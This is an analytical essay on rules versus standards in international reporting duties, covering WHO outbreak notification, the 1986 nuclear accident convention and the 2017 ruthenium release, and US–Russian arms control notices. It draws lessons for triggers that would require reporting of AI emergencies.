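*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example of a cholera outbreak in a province that does not normally have the disease, where an unusually high share of patients die. The event is serious and unexpected, so the state must report it. Suppose instead that cholera appears in a crowded port that has a few dozen cases every rainy season, and nearly everyone recovers. An experienced official would probably call this neither serious nor unusual. But the guidance on seriousness mentions pathogens with a high potential to cause epidemics and areas of high population density, and past cholera outbreaks have led to trade restrictions. Someone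 who follows the guidance literally could answer "yes" to two of the four questions for an outbreak that happens every year.

In early 2003, nobody knew what was causing SARS, a pneumonia that hospital staff were catching. The annex gives cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact and an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. The outbreak would therefore have produced two "yes" answers before anyone identified the virus and before any patient crossed a border. The test treats an unknown cause as a reason to report, whereas a state could not have a duty to report under the old list until somebody had named the disease.

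### Whether officials agree

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, checked whether governments apply the test the same way. Each state has a national focal point, an office that handles communication with WHO under the regulations. The researchers invited 193 of these offices to judge ten fictitious events, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven international experts judged the same events independently, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven agreed on it.

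The offices did well on the five events that the experts thought notifiable, with 76% to 91% of offices saying that each should be reported to WHO. They did much worse on the four events that the experts thought did not need reporting, where only 42% to 60% of offices agreed with the experts. The tenth event was an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, an animal disease that humans very rarely catch. The experts disagreed about whether it was notifiable, but 78% of the offices would have reported it.

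The offices tended to agree when common sense gave an obvious answer, as with drinking water full of arsenic. They split over a moderate rise in dengue, because the annex does not specify how many extra cases are serious. They also split over a bacterium that resisted every antibiotic. Doctors had watched resistance grow for years, so one could argue that it was no longer unexpected. Haustein and colleagues point out that officials would agree fully about dengue only if someone defined a numerical threshold. That would turn this part of the standard into a rule.

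Officials also misapplied the parts that are already rules. One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which a state must always report, yet at least 9% of offices did not say that it should be reported. Some may have been confused because they had to answer the four questions about polio too. Nearly two-thirds of offices broke the two-"yes" rule at least once. On balance, they did so by not reporting events that met it. This seems to have been sensible, because following the rule strictly would have meant reporting more of the events that the experts considered unimportant, without catching significantly more of the important ones.

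Ten invented events are not many, so the study by Edelstein and colleagues is a useful check. One investigator applied the test to the 175 real events, using only information that was available when each one happened. The results can be set against the three experts' verdicts in hindsight:

| | Test required notice | Test did not require notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Of international concern** | 44 | 2 |
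| **Not of international concern** | 80 | 49 |

The test missed only 4% of the events that mattered, compared with at least 41% for a list of known diseases, but it produced nearly two unnecessary reports for every useful one. The investigator's answer matched the experts' in 50% of cases on whether an event would be serious, 58% on whether it was unusual, and 81% on international spread. The low agreement on seriousness is a bad sign for any AI trigger that depends mainly on the word "serious".

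Unnecessary reports have done little harm so far because there have been few. By December 2011, for instance, WHO's secure website for member states had listed only 24 events reported by the United States in four and a half years, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half involved influenza. The others included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill. Drafters in 2005 could easily have listed influenza, but it is hard to imagine them listing all the rest.

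Neither study can show how often governments withhold reports. The focal points were judging someone else's imaginary outbreak and had nothing to lose by reporting it, and Edelstein's investigator had no stake either. The 4% is therefore an estimate of what an honest reader of the test would miss. Haustein and colleagues mention a WHO audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information. They suspect the causes are weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic worries, and note that such worries already discouraged reporting under the old list, even though its entries were clear.

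Asking officials directly does not help much. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Most of their reasons were innocent, such as judging an outbreak to be local, but one answered "maybe fear of its impact". Officials who have hidden an outbreak are unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire, so the true figure could be much higher.

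### Whether warnings became faster

If the general test worked better than the list, warnings should have come faster once the new regulations entered into force in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues studied 347 outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 that WHO had reported in its public outbreak news. They estimated when each outbreak began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard about it. The median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 days to become public.

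Discovery became much faster after June 2007. On any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to come to light than before. But when the researchers split the data at June of other years, the largest improvement was at June 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. Governments may have started preparing early. They had also just been through SARS, and online systems for spotting outbreaks in news reports were spreading at the same time. The study cannot separate these causes.

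For a notification trigger, the time taken to announce an outbreak matters more than the time taken to discover it, because a state cannot report an outbreak it has not noticed. The rate of public announcement rose by 18% after 2007, but this change was small enough to be chance (95% confidence interval from a 7% fall to a 49% rise). Outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public did fall, from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

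This is weak evidence against the general test, because a state can notify WHO confidentially weeks before the public hears anything. The sample also leaves out outbreaks that never appeared in WHO's public reports, which would include those that states hid most successfully. The only safe conclusion is that replacing the list did not clearly improve how quickly the world heard about outbreaks.

### Reports that do not come from the government

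WHO can act before a state applies the test, because Article 9 of the regulations allows it to use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors and aid groups. It must then ask the state concerned to verify them. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever information it has. If the state turns down an offer to work together on assessing the event, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. States also have a duty, in effect, to report on each other, since a state that finds an infected traveller arriving from abroad should inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as it can.

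Hamblion and colleagues, who work for WHO, continue their cholera example to show how this operates:

1. An analyst in Geneva finds a news article about unexplained deaths, with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea.
2. The analyst compares it with other reports and with past disease patterns in the area, and talks to WHO's cholera specialists.
3. WHO's office in the country asks the health ministry, which confirms the outbreak the next day.
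4. The national focal point formally notifies WHO.

WHO already knows about the outbreak by the time the formal notice arrives. A government tempted to read "serious" narrowly has to consider that WHO staff may have seen reports of the outbreak in the local press. Most treaties with a general test have nobody who learns of events independently of the governments that must report them.

Reporting to WHO is also less risky for a state than a public announcement. WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other countries until certain conditions are met, for example when WHO has confirmed international spread or when control measures are unlikely to work. A government can therefore report an uncertain case without immediately alarming its trading partners.

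WHO can ask questions and publish answers, but it cannot enter a country without permission or fine a government that says nothing. Saad Duque, Greene-Cramer and colleagues (2024) say in *Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture* that verification is one of the steps that slow WHO down, especially in remote areas and war zones. At the first emergency committee meeting on COVID-19, on 22 January 2020, WHO announced that it did not have enough data from China to reach a decision.

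The system also relies on diseases being hard to hide. Patients go to hospital, relatives talk and travellers fall ill abroad. An AI agent's attack on foreign hospitals would leave similar traces, but the theft of a model's weights might leave none outside the company. An AI body with WHO's powers would probably be much better at detecting the attack than the theft.

### How many signals for each emergency

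WHO's monitoring gives a real measure of how many screening decisions lie behind each emergency. The following figures are for a typical month, from a presentation by WHO (2025), with the ratios calculated from them:

| Stage | Number a month | Number per verified event |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information retrieved | 9 million | 257,000 |
| Signals scanned | 60,000 | 1,700 |
| Relevant signals | about 1,000 | 29 |
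| New events verified | 35 | 1 |

The larger numbers mostly reflect how software collects and filters text, and WHO counts signals differently in different publications. WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) gives 1.2 million signals and 494 verified threats for 2024, or about 2,400 signals per verified threat. But the *Weekly Epidemiological Record* counted 666,000 "raw signals" in a single week of June 2026.

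The later stages match screening decisions better because people have to think about each signal. In that week of June 2026, 36 signals received a detailed assessment and WHO verified four new events, a ratio of nine to one. The signals included a missing radioactive source in the Americas and a mass death of seals from bird flu. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, found 1,418 potential signals and 92 confirmed events in 2024, or about fifteen to one, according to its *Epidemic intelligence*. People probably assess between 9 and 30 signals for every event that turns out to be real.

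Most real events are still not international emergencies. Saad Duque and colleagues report a median of 280 events a year between 2004 and 2023, which implies roughly 3,600 between mid-2007 and early 2020. During that time, WHO called emergency committees for nine events and declared six of them emergencies, or about one in every 600 events. At 9 to 30 signals per event, people assessed roughly 5,000 to 18,000 signals for each declared emergency.

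The invented AI example broke even at one emergency per 280 screening decisions, which now looks cautious. The cost model would favour a rule with this much screening. States chose a general test anyway, which makes sense if they cared more about missing another SARS than about the cost of assessing signals.

However, WHO does most of this work, rather than the states that have the duty to notify. Haustein and colleagues asked focal points how often they had used Annex 2 in the previous year. Of those that answered, 23 said at least weekly and 20 said monthly. That comes to at least 1,400 uses a year, or about five for each event that WHO records in a typical year, though the number may be unusually high because this was during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Half of the focal points used it less than once a month, and 18% had not used it at all.

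This division of labour makes the general test easier to apply. WHO's specialists apply the same four questions hundreds of times a year and get quicker at it, whereas an official who sees the annex twice a year has to work out again each time what "significant risk" means. Without a central body, each AI company and government would be in the same position as that official.

### Emergency committees and the missing precedents

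WHO's emergency committees are a fair test of whether a standard becomes more predictable as decisions accumulate. These groups of experts advise the Director-General on whether an event meets the definition of an international emergency. They do so after the state has decided to notify, and their members do not work for the government that has the outbreak, but like the state, they have to apply vague words to rare events.

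Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read the statements from all 66 meetings held on the nine events. They looked for the three parts of the definition: an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through international spread, and the need for a coordinated response. They found that the committees often did not say which parts an event had met, and interpreted them differently from one outbreak to the next:

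- In February 2016 the committee on Zika recommended declaring an emergency without mentioning the risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response.
- In the same year the committee on yellow fever decided against an emergency, although it said that the disease threatened other countries and that more international support was needed.
- The committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by a virus new to science, met ten times and never called the event extraordinary. Gaps in knowledge about the virus had counted towards calling influenza in 2009 extraordinary.
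- In June 2019 the committee on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that it had spread to Uganda, but still advised against an emergency. It changed its advice a month later.

The committees may have reasoned more consistently in private, since Mullen and colleagues examined only the written statements. But states and outside observers can only learn from what a committee publishes. Later statements have explained the decisions more fully, though the committees still apply the criteria unevenly. A health ministry could not have used the statements from thirteen years and 66 meetings to predict the next decision with much confidence.

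Part of the reason may be that the committees were also considering the consequences of declaring an emergency. One of the Congo committees debated possible unintended consequences, and the Director-General has worried about the travel and trade restrictions that may follow. Even independent experts have a reason to interpret the criteria strictly if they dislike the consequences of a finding, and a government deciding whether to report its own outbreak has a much stronger reason.

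### The 2024 amendments

States agreed on amendments in June 2024. These took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, as set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). They did not change the four questions, the two-"yes" rule or the list of four always-notifiable diseases.

The main change to the trigger is that the "any other event" category now explicitly includes clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. This is a small step towards a rule, because officials must now assess such clusters, but the four questions still determine whether the state must report them. After SARS, drafters similarly added that disease to the always-notify list. The new wording is more useful because it describes a type of event, so it also covers future outbreaks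 of unknown pneumonia.

The amendments also add more standards by creating a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which requires, among other things, a high risk of "wide geographical spread" and of "substantial" social or economic disruption. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies, and the new level does not change what a state has to report. The amendments do not add an intermediate level below a full emergency, which the Director-General had said might make the committees' decisions easier.

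Two provisions became firmer, though no more precise, by changing "may" to "should". A state should now keep WHO informed when an event does not require notification or there is too little information to complete the test. WHO should now share information with other countries when a state refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough.

States did not adopt a proposal that would have moved the regime clearly towards rules. WHO's (2023) compilation of draft amendments shows that India, the United States and New Zealand wanted the notification article to require an assessment within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the relevant information. Russia and Malaysia proposed something very similar. An outsider could have used the date of an email to check whether a state had met that deadline. The final text keeps the 48 hours in the annex on national capacities, but the notification article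 still sets no time limit for an assessment.

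## Nuclear accidents: a general test applied by the state that has the accident

WHO can ask a government about an outbreak reported in a newspaper, and the government has a day to respond. The nuclear convention gives the IAEA no similar power. The state that has the accident decides whether the convention applies, and other states may never find out how it decided.

States wrote the convention because of Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radioactivity. The convention opened for signature that September.

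### Four conditions for a warning

The text, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a warning when an accident meets four conditions:

1. It involves a listed facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material escapes, or is likely to.
3. The material has crossed an international border, or may do so.
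4. The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list in the first condition is so broad that it rarely determines whether a state must report an accident. It covers reactors "wherever located", including those in submarines, and it even covers radioactive sources in hospitals. Its main omission is nuclear weapons. The second and third conditions require predictions, but an engineer with a weather forecast can make reasonable ones.

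The fourth condition is the general test. "Significance" might mean a radiation dose above a legal limit, milk too contaminated to sell, or only enough radioactivity to justify extra monitoring. The release also has to be significant for another state, so the state that has the accident must guess how seriously its neighbour would take it.

Under Article 6, a state that is already "providing information" under the convention must reply promptly to questions from an affected country. A state that has stayed silent does not have to answer them.

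### Why the text has no number

Experts from 62 countries drafted the convention in Vienna in under four weeks. The record of their final meeting is in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Several of them complained that the threshold was undefined, but none of the proposals on scope attached to the record contains a number. Nobody said outright why the threshold had no number, though the record suggests some reasons.

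Governments did not agree on how much radiation mattered. The Swiss expert said that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and would probably do the same with "radiological safety significance". He wanted the IAEA and WHO to define the phrase in "concrete and uniform terms". Canada, Portugal, Luxembourg and Austria had similar complaints. Choosing any number that August would have implied that some governments had been careless in the spring, or that others had thrown away vegetables that were safe to eat.

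The experts also spent much of their effort on whether the convention should cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted it to cover every nuclear accident. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The clause on voluntary notification resolved the disagreement on the last day. Sweden suggested leaving "well-defined trigger levels" to agreements between neighbouring states.

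The undefined phrase predates Chernobyl. It appears in the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, prepared in 1984. They recommended basing the threshold on a range of possible accidents instead of a single reference accident. A range makes technical sense because the same release could be harmless in the middle of a large country and dangerous ten kilometres from a border, especially if it rains.

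The 1985 guidelines also contained a provision much closer to a rule. A state should warn its neighbour when a plant alerts off-site authorities under its emergency plan and the plant's emergency planning zone extends across the border. Any shift supervisor could apply this test. But planning zones reach a few tens of kilometres at most, and Chernobyl was several hundred kilometres from the nearest foreign country, so the provision would not have required the Soviet Union to warn anyone.

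Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed alternative wording under which a state's emergency measures to protect its own population would help to trigger its duty to report. The reasoning was that if a government is evacuating its own people, its neighbours should know. According to the Italian expert, opponents said this went beyond the group's mandate, which concerned accidents with possible effects across borders.

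The Netherlands preferred a slightly different version, in which an accident would count if the state's existing regulations called for an extensive response outside the plant. The Dutch expert thought this would bring "a degree of objectivity", but nobody found wording that everyone could accept. He accepted the final text because he believed it implicitly included this test. Other states could easily deny that, since the test is not written in the text.

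Italy's expert objected to a duty to notify that arose only if the state that had the accident itself judged both that the release would cross a border and that it would matter there. He thought the duty should apply until it was clear that an accident would not affect other countries. Australia wanted a presumption in favour of notification. The chairman concluded that the proposals on thresholds might need further study.

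### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

A release in the autumn of 2017 tested the convention because no state admitted to it. Around the start of October, monitoring stations in most European countries found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear fuel, on their air filters. *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) compiles the measurements, the highest of which were above 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. These concentrations were far too low to harm anyone, but their presence over such a wide area meant that a large amount must have escaped somewhere.

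The radioactive material on the filters was almost pure ruthenium. A damaged reactor would also have released iodine, caesium and other elements, so the finding pointed to a plant that separates the elements in used fuel. The fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. The pattern of concentrations across Europe suggested a source in the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses fuel. Masson and colleagues proposed a possible link with an order for a powerful cerium source for a physics experiment, which would have required recently used fuel.

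France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, had already estimated in November 2017 that 100 to 300 terabecquerels had escaped in the last week of September, somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second.) It said that a release of that size in France would have required the authorities to protect people within a few kilometres of the site, and that some food within a few tens of kilometres might have exceeded legal limits.

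The IAEA asked European governments what they had measured and whether they knew of a cause. None reported an accident. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, said nothing had gone wrong at its plants. In November Russia's weather service published readings from the Urals, including one near Mayak that was 986 times higher than the month before. Mayak said it was not the source, and Russian officials stressed that the levels were well within safety limits. A Rosatom commission later suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, although the IAEA had found no sign of one. In 2018 a Russian institute convened an international panel, which did not identify the source.

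The case against Mayak is strong but circumstantial, because no independent investigator has shown which building the ruthenium came from. If it did come from Mayak, the first three conditions are easily met. Russia is a party to the convention, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), and a reprocessing plant is on the list. Material escaped and crossed several borders.

The fourth condition is much harder to judge. The doses in Europe were negligible, so in hindsight the release had no radiological safety significance for the countries that detected it. But the condition is met if the release *could* be significant, and someone at the plant on the first night would not have known where the wind would take it. Kazakhstan is roughly 200 kilometres away, while IRSN estimated that the danger to people would extend a few kilometres and the problem with food a few tens of kilometres,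 well short of the border. An honest official could have concluded that the convention did not require a warning, or could have sent one in case rain brought the material down over Kazakhstan.

### Whether a number would have helped

The proposals from 1986 and two invented numerical triggers can be tried on this case, assuming that the release came from Mayak:

| Trigger | Was a warning due? | Could other states have shown a breach? |
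|---|---|---|
| "Radiological safety significance for another State" | Arguable | No |
| The accident state took measures to protect its own population | No, unless it took some in secret | No |
| The state's regulations called for an extensive response outside the plant | Probably, if they resembled French practice | Only with access to the regulations and the site |
| More than 100 terabecquerels escaped | Probably | Probably, if they could prove where it came from |
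| Monitors in another state detected the material above a set level | Yes, if the level was low enough | Yes, with the same proof, but the cloud had already arrived |

The trigger based on protective measures works badly here, because a government that wants to hide an accident can choose not to evacuate anyone. The trigger might even give it a reason not to. The Dutch version avoids this problem because it depends on what the regulations required, whatever the government did.

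Russia relied mainly on denying that its plant was the source, which a state can do under any reporting trigger. A limit of 100 terabecquerels would have removed the argument about significance but would not have prevented that denial. Such a denial is concealment, in which a government disputes the facts, rather than withholding, in which it disputes the meaning of the test.

The vague test even allowed Russia to disclose the accident late without admitting a violation. It could have said that a fault at Mayak had released some ruthenium, that its experts had judged the amount insignificant abroad, and that it was now sharing the data voluntarily under the article on voluntary notice. Under a numerical trigger, Russia would have admitted a violation by making the same statement a month late. Russia made no such statement, which suggests that the wording of the test was not the main obstacle.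 Either the government was determined to hide the accident, perhaps to protect Mayak's business or for military reasons, or nobody at the plant had told it.

Concealment therefore gives little reason to prefer one trigger over the other. If governments would hide a share *h* of accidents under any wording, *hL* appears on both sides of the earlier comparison and cancels out. Concealment matters to the choice only if the wording changes how often governments hide accidents. A numerical limit might discourage them, since other states could say exactly which limit the release had exceeded, or it might encourage them by making a late report more embarrassing. One case cannot show which effect is larger.

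Monitoring would probably have made more difference. The Argentine expert complained in 1986 that the drafters had dropped an article requiring affected countries to send the IAEA their contamination measurements. In 2017 European laboratories shared theirs anyway, which is why the release is known at all.

### Who decides what the test means

Russia could stay silent because nobody else had to rule on "significance". Kaplow assumes that an adjudicator will decide what a standard requires. Under the nuclear convention, the state that has the accident decides first, and usually nobody reviews its decision. States that disagree must consult each other. If they haven't settled the dispute after a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has used its right under the convention to opt out of both. No state took Russia to arbitration over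 the ruthenium. A ruling in 2019 would have been little use in dealing with a cloud that had passed in 2017, but it could have clarified the test for later accidents.

It is sensible to let the accident state judge first. The American expert in 1986 welcomed that responsibility for reporting was clear and that it fell on the state best informed about the accident. If several states were responsible, each might wait for another. But these reasons do not justify making the accident state's judgment final, because states that review it later may have the plant's records and their own measurements.

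Kaplow remarks that rules can prevent abuse by limiting officials' discretion. This argument is stronger for reporting between states, because the official who decides whether to report works for the government that the report would embarrass.

Governments know this when they negotiate, so their choice of wording depends partly on whether they expect to give warnings or receive them. Bodansky (2004), in *Rules vs. Standards in International Environmental Law*, suggests that states presumably want effective norms when they mainly care about other countries' compliance, and less effective ones when they mainly want to keep their own freedom of action. The 1986 record fits this fairly well. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but had one of the world's largest nuclear plants near its border, said the threshold was not precise enough. The United States, with a large nuclear industry and a nuclear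 arsenal, called the draft fully adequate. France wanted to cover accidents of every kind but said that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information for national security. But interests do not explain every country's position, since Switzerland and Canada had reactors of their own and still asked for a clearer test.

Kotowski and colleagues describe another way a well-informed party can exploit a standard. Their main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold when only the banks know what this would cost them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra capital is worth 10 to the public, and that holding it costs a bank 6 if it plans from the start but 11 if it has to restructure later. Under a rule announced in advance, the bank complies and society gains 4. Under a standard that the regulator defines later, the bank can begin with little capital and wait.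 Requiring more would then cost 11 for a benefit of 10, so the regulator doesn't require it.

Silence after an accident can work in the same way. A warning is very useful on the first day but of little use after a month, so by the time other governments suspect something, they have less to gain by objecting. If they don't object, the next state can also cite their inaction as evidence of what "significance" means. In the model, the problem is worst when one bank is large enough to influence the standard by itself, and it disappears when there are many small banks. Only a few countries have large nuclear industries, and even fewer have companies at the frontier of AI.

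The comparison has limits. In the model, only the cost is secret, and the regulator can see how much capital each bank holds and compel it to hold more. After a nuclear accident, the event itself may be secret, and nobody can compel a report. Standards in the model also let a regulator facing many small banks learn from what they do and then set a better requirement, which helps most when it is very unsure what the requirement should be. The convention mostly lacks this advantage, because a state's silence looks the same whether nothing happened, something trivial happened or the government is hiding a serious accident.

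### The case for leaving states some discretion

Hartigan (2016), in *In or Out?*, uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) to argue instead that standards help an agreement enforce itself when members suffer unexpected shocks and cannot see exactly how well the others are complying. For example, a government whose steel industry is collapsing might open its market slightly less than it promised. If the promise was a precise rule, the government has to break the rule, renegotiate or face a formal dispute. Under a standard, it can fall a little short and then recover, which is easier and less confrontational. The agreement survives because members keep their shortfalls small enough that others cannot easily distinguish the effects from those of the shock.

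Two of these conditions clearly hold for nuclear accidents. An accident is a shock, and other countries cannot easily tell whether a state has complied. A third partly holds, because an incomplete warning is often useful. If a government reports a release but says nothing about the cause, its neighbours can still test their milk. If a treaty punished every incomplete report, states might make fewer reports.

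But Hartigan's argument also requires a standard demanding enough for other states to tell falling short from not complying at all. The nuclear test doesn't let them do this, because a state that honestly judges a release insignificant and a state that hides a serious one both send no notification. In the WTO, formal disputes and the standard of evidence they require also help restrain members. The nuclear convention's dispute procedure is slow and optional, and nobody has agreed what evidence would show that a release "could be" significant.

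Trade also continues every day, so other members can penalize a member that cheats the following month. Nuclear accidents are rare, and a state that received no warning of one could hardly retaliate by hiding an accident of its own, since that would mostly harm bystanders.

Hartigan's argument might work better if drafters required a short notice of every release above a low, fixed amount and let the state judge how much detail to add and how soon. Other states could then tell a brief or evasive notice from a failure to report. For AI emergencies, a company's government might have to report within a day that it was investigating a possible loss of model weights, but could withhold the model's name. The French reservation about national security would be easier to accommodate in decisions about detail and timing than in a test that determines whether the state reports at all.

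### Detail added after 1986

The convention's text has not changed, but the IAEA's 2015 safety requirements, *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, give officials examples of emergencies that concern more than one state. One is a "general emergency" at a plant that could lead to a significant release across a border. Operators declare a general emergency when people outside the site need protection, so this example resembles what the Netherlands had wanted in 1986. A plant manager can apply it without guessing how another country will react, but someone still has to decide whether a release across the border could be "significant".

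The other addition is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It rates events from 1 to 7, and those at level 4 or above count as accidents. The rating depends partly on how much radioactive material escaped, expressed as an equivalent amount of iodine-131. Level 4 covers releases equivalent to tens to hundreds of terabecquerels, and level 7 begins in the tens of thousands. A becquerel of ruthenium-106 counts for more than a becquerel of iodine-131, so IRSN's estimate of the 2017 release would put it at level 4 or higher, even though the doses abroad were trivial.

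That result shows that the scale would be an awkward trigger for the treaty. A level 4 accident may matter only to people living near the plant, while a smaller release beside a border could matter to the country on the other side. The scale is meant to tell the public how serious an event is. Governments agreed to report events at level 2 or above to the IAEA within 24 hours, but reporting is voluntary, and the state concerned chooses the rating.

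The guidance and the scale make the general test somewhat more like a rule and make self-serving judgements easier to challenge. Japan told the IAEA about the Fukushima emergency on the first day of the accident in March 2011. It provisionally rated the accident 4, raised the rating to 5 six days later, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April. The French nuclear regulator had rated it 6 within days of the accident.

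## Military notifications and chemical weapons: why inspectors need lists

The United States and Russia have had two very different duties to report to each other on their nuclear weapons. The New START treaty listed routine events, such as moving a missile, and the two governments exchanged thousands of notices about them. A 1971 agreement covers accidents and uses a general test instead of a list. Kaplow's argument about frequency predicts this split, with a rule for common events and a standard for rare ones. But inspectors can also check a list, which gives a government that distrusts its rival another reason to want one.

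### Six notices a day

New START took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and had to keep it up to date. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) quotes the main duty: "Each Party shall notify the other Party about changes in data". A protocol specified the notices and their deadlines, such as a full update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period.

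Applying the entries took very little judgement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* notes, for example, that the United States had to report a heavy bomber that left its home country for more than 24 hours. An officer can apply that rule with a clock and a map, without deciding whether the trip is "significant".

The United States and Russia exchanged 1,800 notices in the first year of New START. The total had reached 23,609 by 7 April 2022, or nearly six a day since the treaty began, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Under the invented costs used earlier for an AI trigger, a list became cheaper than a general test after 850 decisions. The two countries exchanged that many notices in about six months.

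Russia sent its last New START notices in February 2023, when it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and the United States began withholding its own that June. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits informally.

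### The 1971 duty to report accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in September 1971, and it has no expiry date. Each country must immediately notify the other of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". They must also notify each other when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or when something interferes with those systems, but only if this could create a risk of war.

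A general test makes sense here. A bomber might drop a warhead by mistake, a crew might launch a missile without orders, or terrorists might set off a stolen bomb. Nobody in 1971 could have listed every such possibility, and an omission could have been catastrophic. The same agreement uses a rule for one predictable event. It requires each side to announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory toward the other.

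There seems to be no public record of either government sending a notice expressly under the accident clause. The closest case came in October 1986, when an explosion and fire crippled the K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, near Bermuda. The Soviet government soon told Washington about the accident and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. If that was correct, the agreement arguably did not require a notice.

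In November 1979, a training scenario running on American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack. The press reported the false alarm, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then complained to President Carter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The outside world did not learn of the 1983 incident until the 1990s.

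Either government could have defended its silence by pointing out that its warning systems had produced bad data without detecting any objects, and that officers had recognised the mistake before anyone retaliated. The obvious reply is that a false report of a nuclear attack "could create a risk" of war if anything could. Nobody had to decide which reading was correct.

Three incidents cannot prove much, but they suggest when a general test might work without verification. The K-219 was on fire off the American coast, where the US Navy was almost certain to notice it. The Soviet Union also had a strong reason to explain itself, because silence about a damaged missile submarine might have alarmed a country able to destroy it. In 1983, nobody outside the Soviet military knew that an incident had occurred.

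### Whether frequency explains the split

The two agreements fit Kaplow's argument well, but differences in what can be verified would also explain the split. A satellite can photograph a missile base but not a false alarm on a screen in a bunker. Telling the two explanations apart requires an event that is rare but easy to check.

New START set a firm rule for a rare event. A country that introduced a new type of missile or bomber had to exhibit it to the other side. By the spring of 2012, the two countries had completed only four of the required exhibitions, compared with more than 2,200 notifications, according to slides from the U.S. State Department. Based on frequency alone, the drafters might have settled for a promise of "appropriate openness" about new weapons instead of a firm duty.

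This evidence is weak. Kaplow thought that even a dozen uses might justify a rule. Also, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) notes, the treaty replaced an earlier one, START, which had been in force for 15 years. Much of the work of deciding what to list had therefore already been done. Still, the evidence suggests that negotiators will write a rule for a rare event if inspectors can use it.

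### How a declaration turns an observation into evidence

Inspections of missile bases show why a list is useful. The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is New START's:

1. Russia declares that a missile at a certain base carries four warheads.
2. American inspectors arrive at short notice and choose that missile from those at the base.
3. They look at the missile and count six warheads.
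4. They compare the count with the declaration.

The treaty let each country decide how to spread its 1,550 warheads across its missiles, so six warheads on one missile are evidence of a breach only because Russia said there were four. The Americans do not have to show that Russia meant to deceive them or that two extra warheads matter.

Suppose instead that the treaty required no declarations, only reports of changes that "significantly affect the strategic balance". The inspectors count the same six warheads. Russia can reasonably reply that two more warheads on one missile make no difference to a balance involving thousands. The Americans then know how many warheads the missile carries but can't show that Russia broke the treaty.

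The inspectors could check up to ten missiles a year in this way. If Russia had made false declarations about one missile in ten, inspectors choosing at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one false declaration in a year (1 − 0.9^10) and a 96% chance in three years. If the false declarations had covered only one missile in a hundred, the chance in a year would have been about 10%. The State Department also valued inspections as a deterrent, since a government that may have to open any of its missiles has less reason to lie about them.

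A mismatch is not always a breach, since a clerk may have typed the wrong number or the deadline for reporting a change may not have passed. The two sides could discuss such problems in the treaty's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. They would have been discussing what happened to a particular missile, which is much easier to settle than what "significantly" means.

Frequent notices also make silence informative. When Russia's notices stopped in February 2023, the United States could declare a breach without revealing secret intelligence. Russia argued that it had lawfully suspended the treaty, but it could not claim that it had nothing to report. Under the 1971 agreement, years of silence could mean that the parties complied perfectly or that they ignored the agreement altogether.

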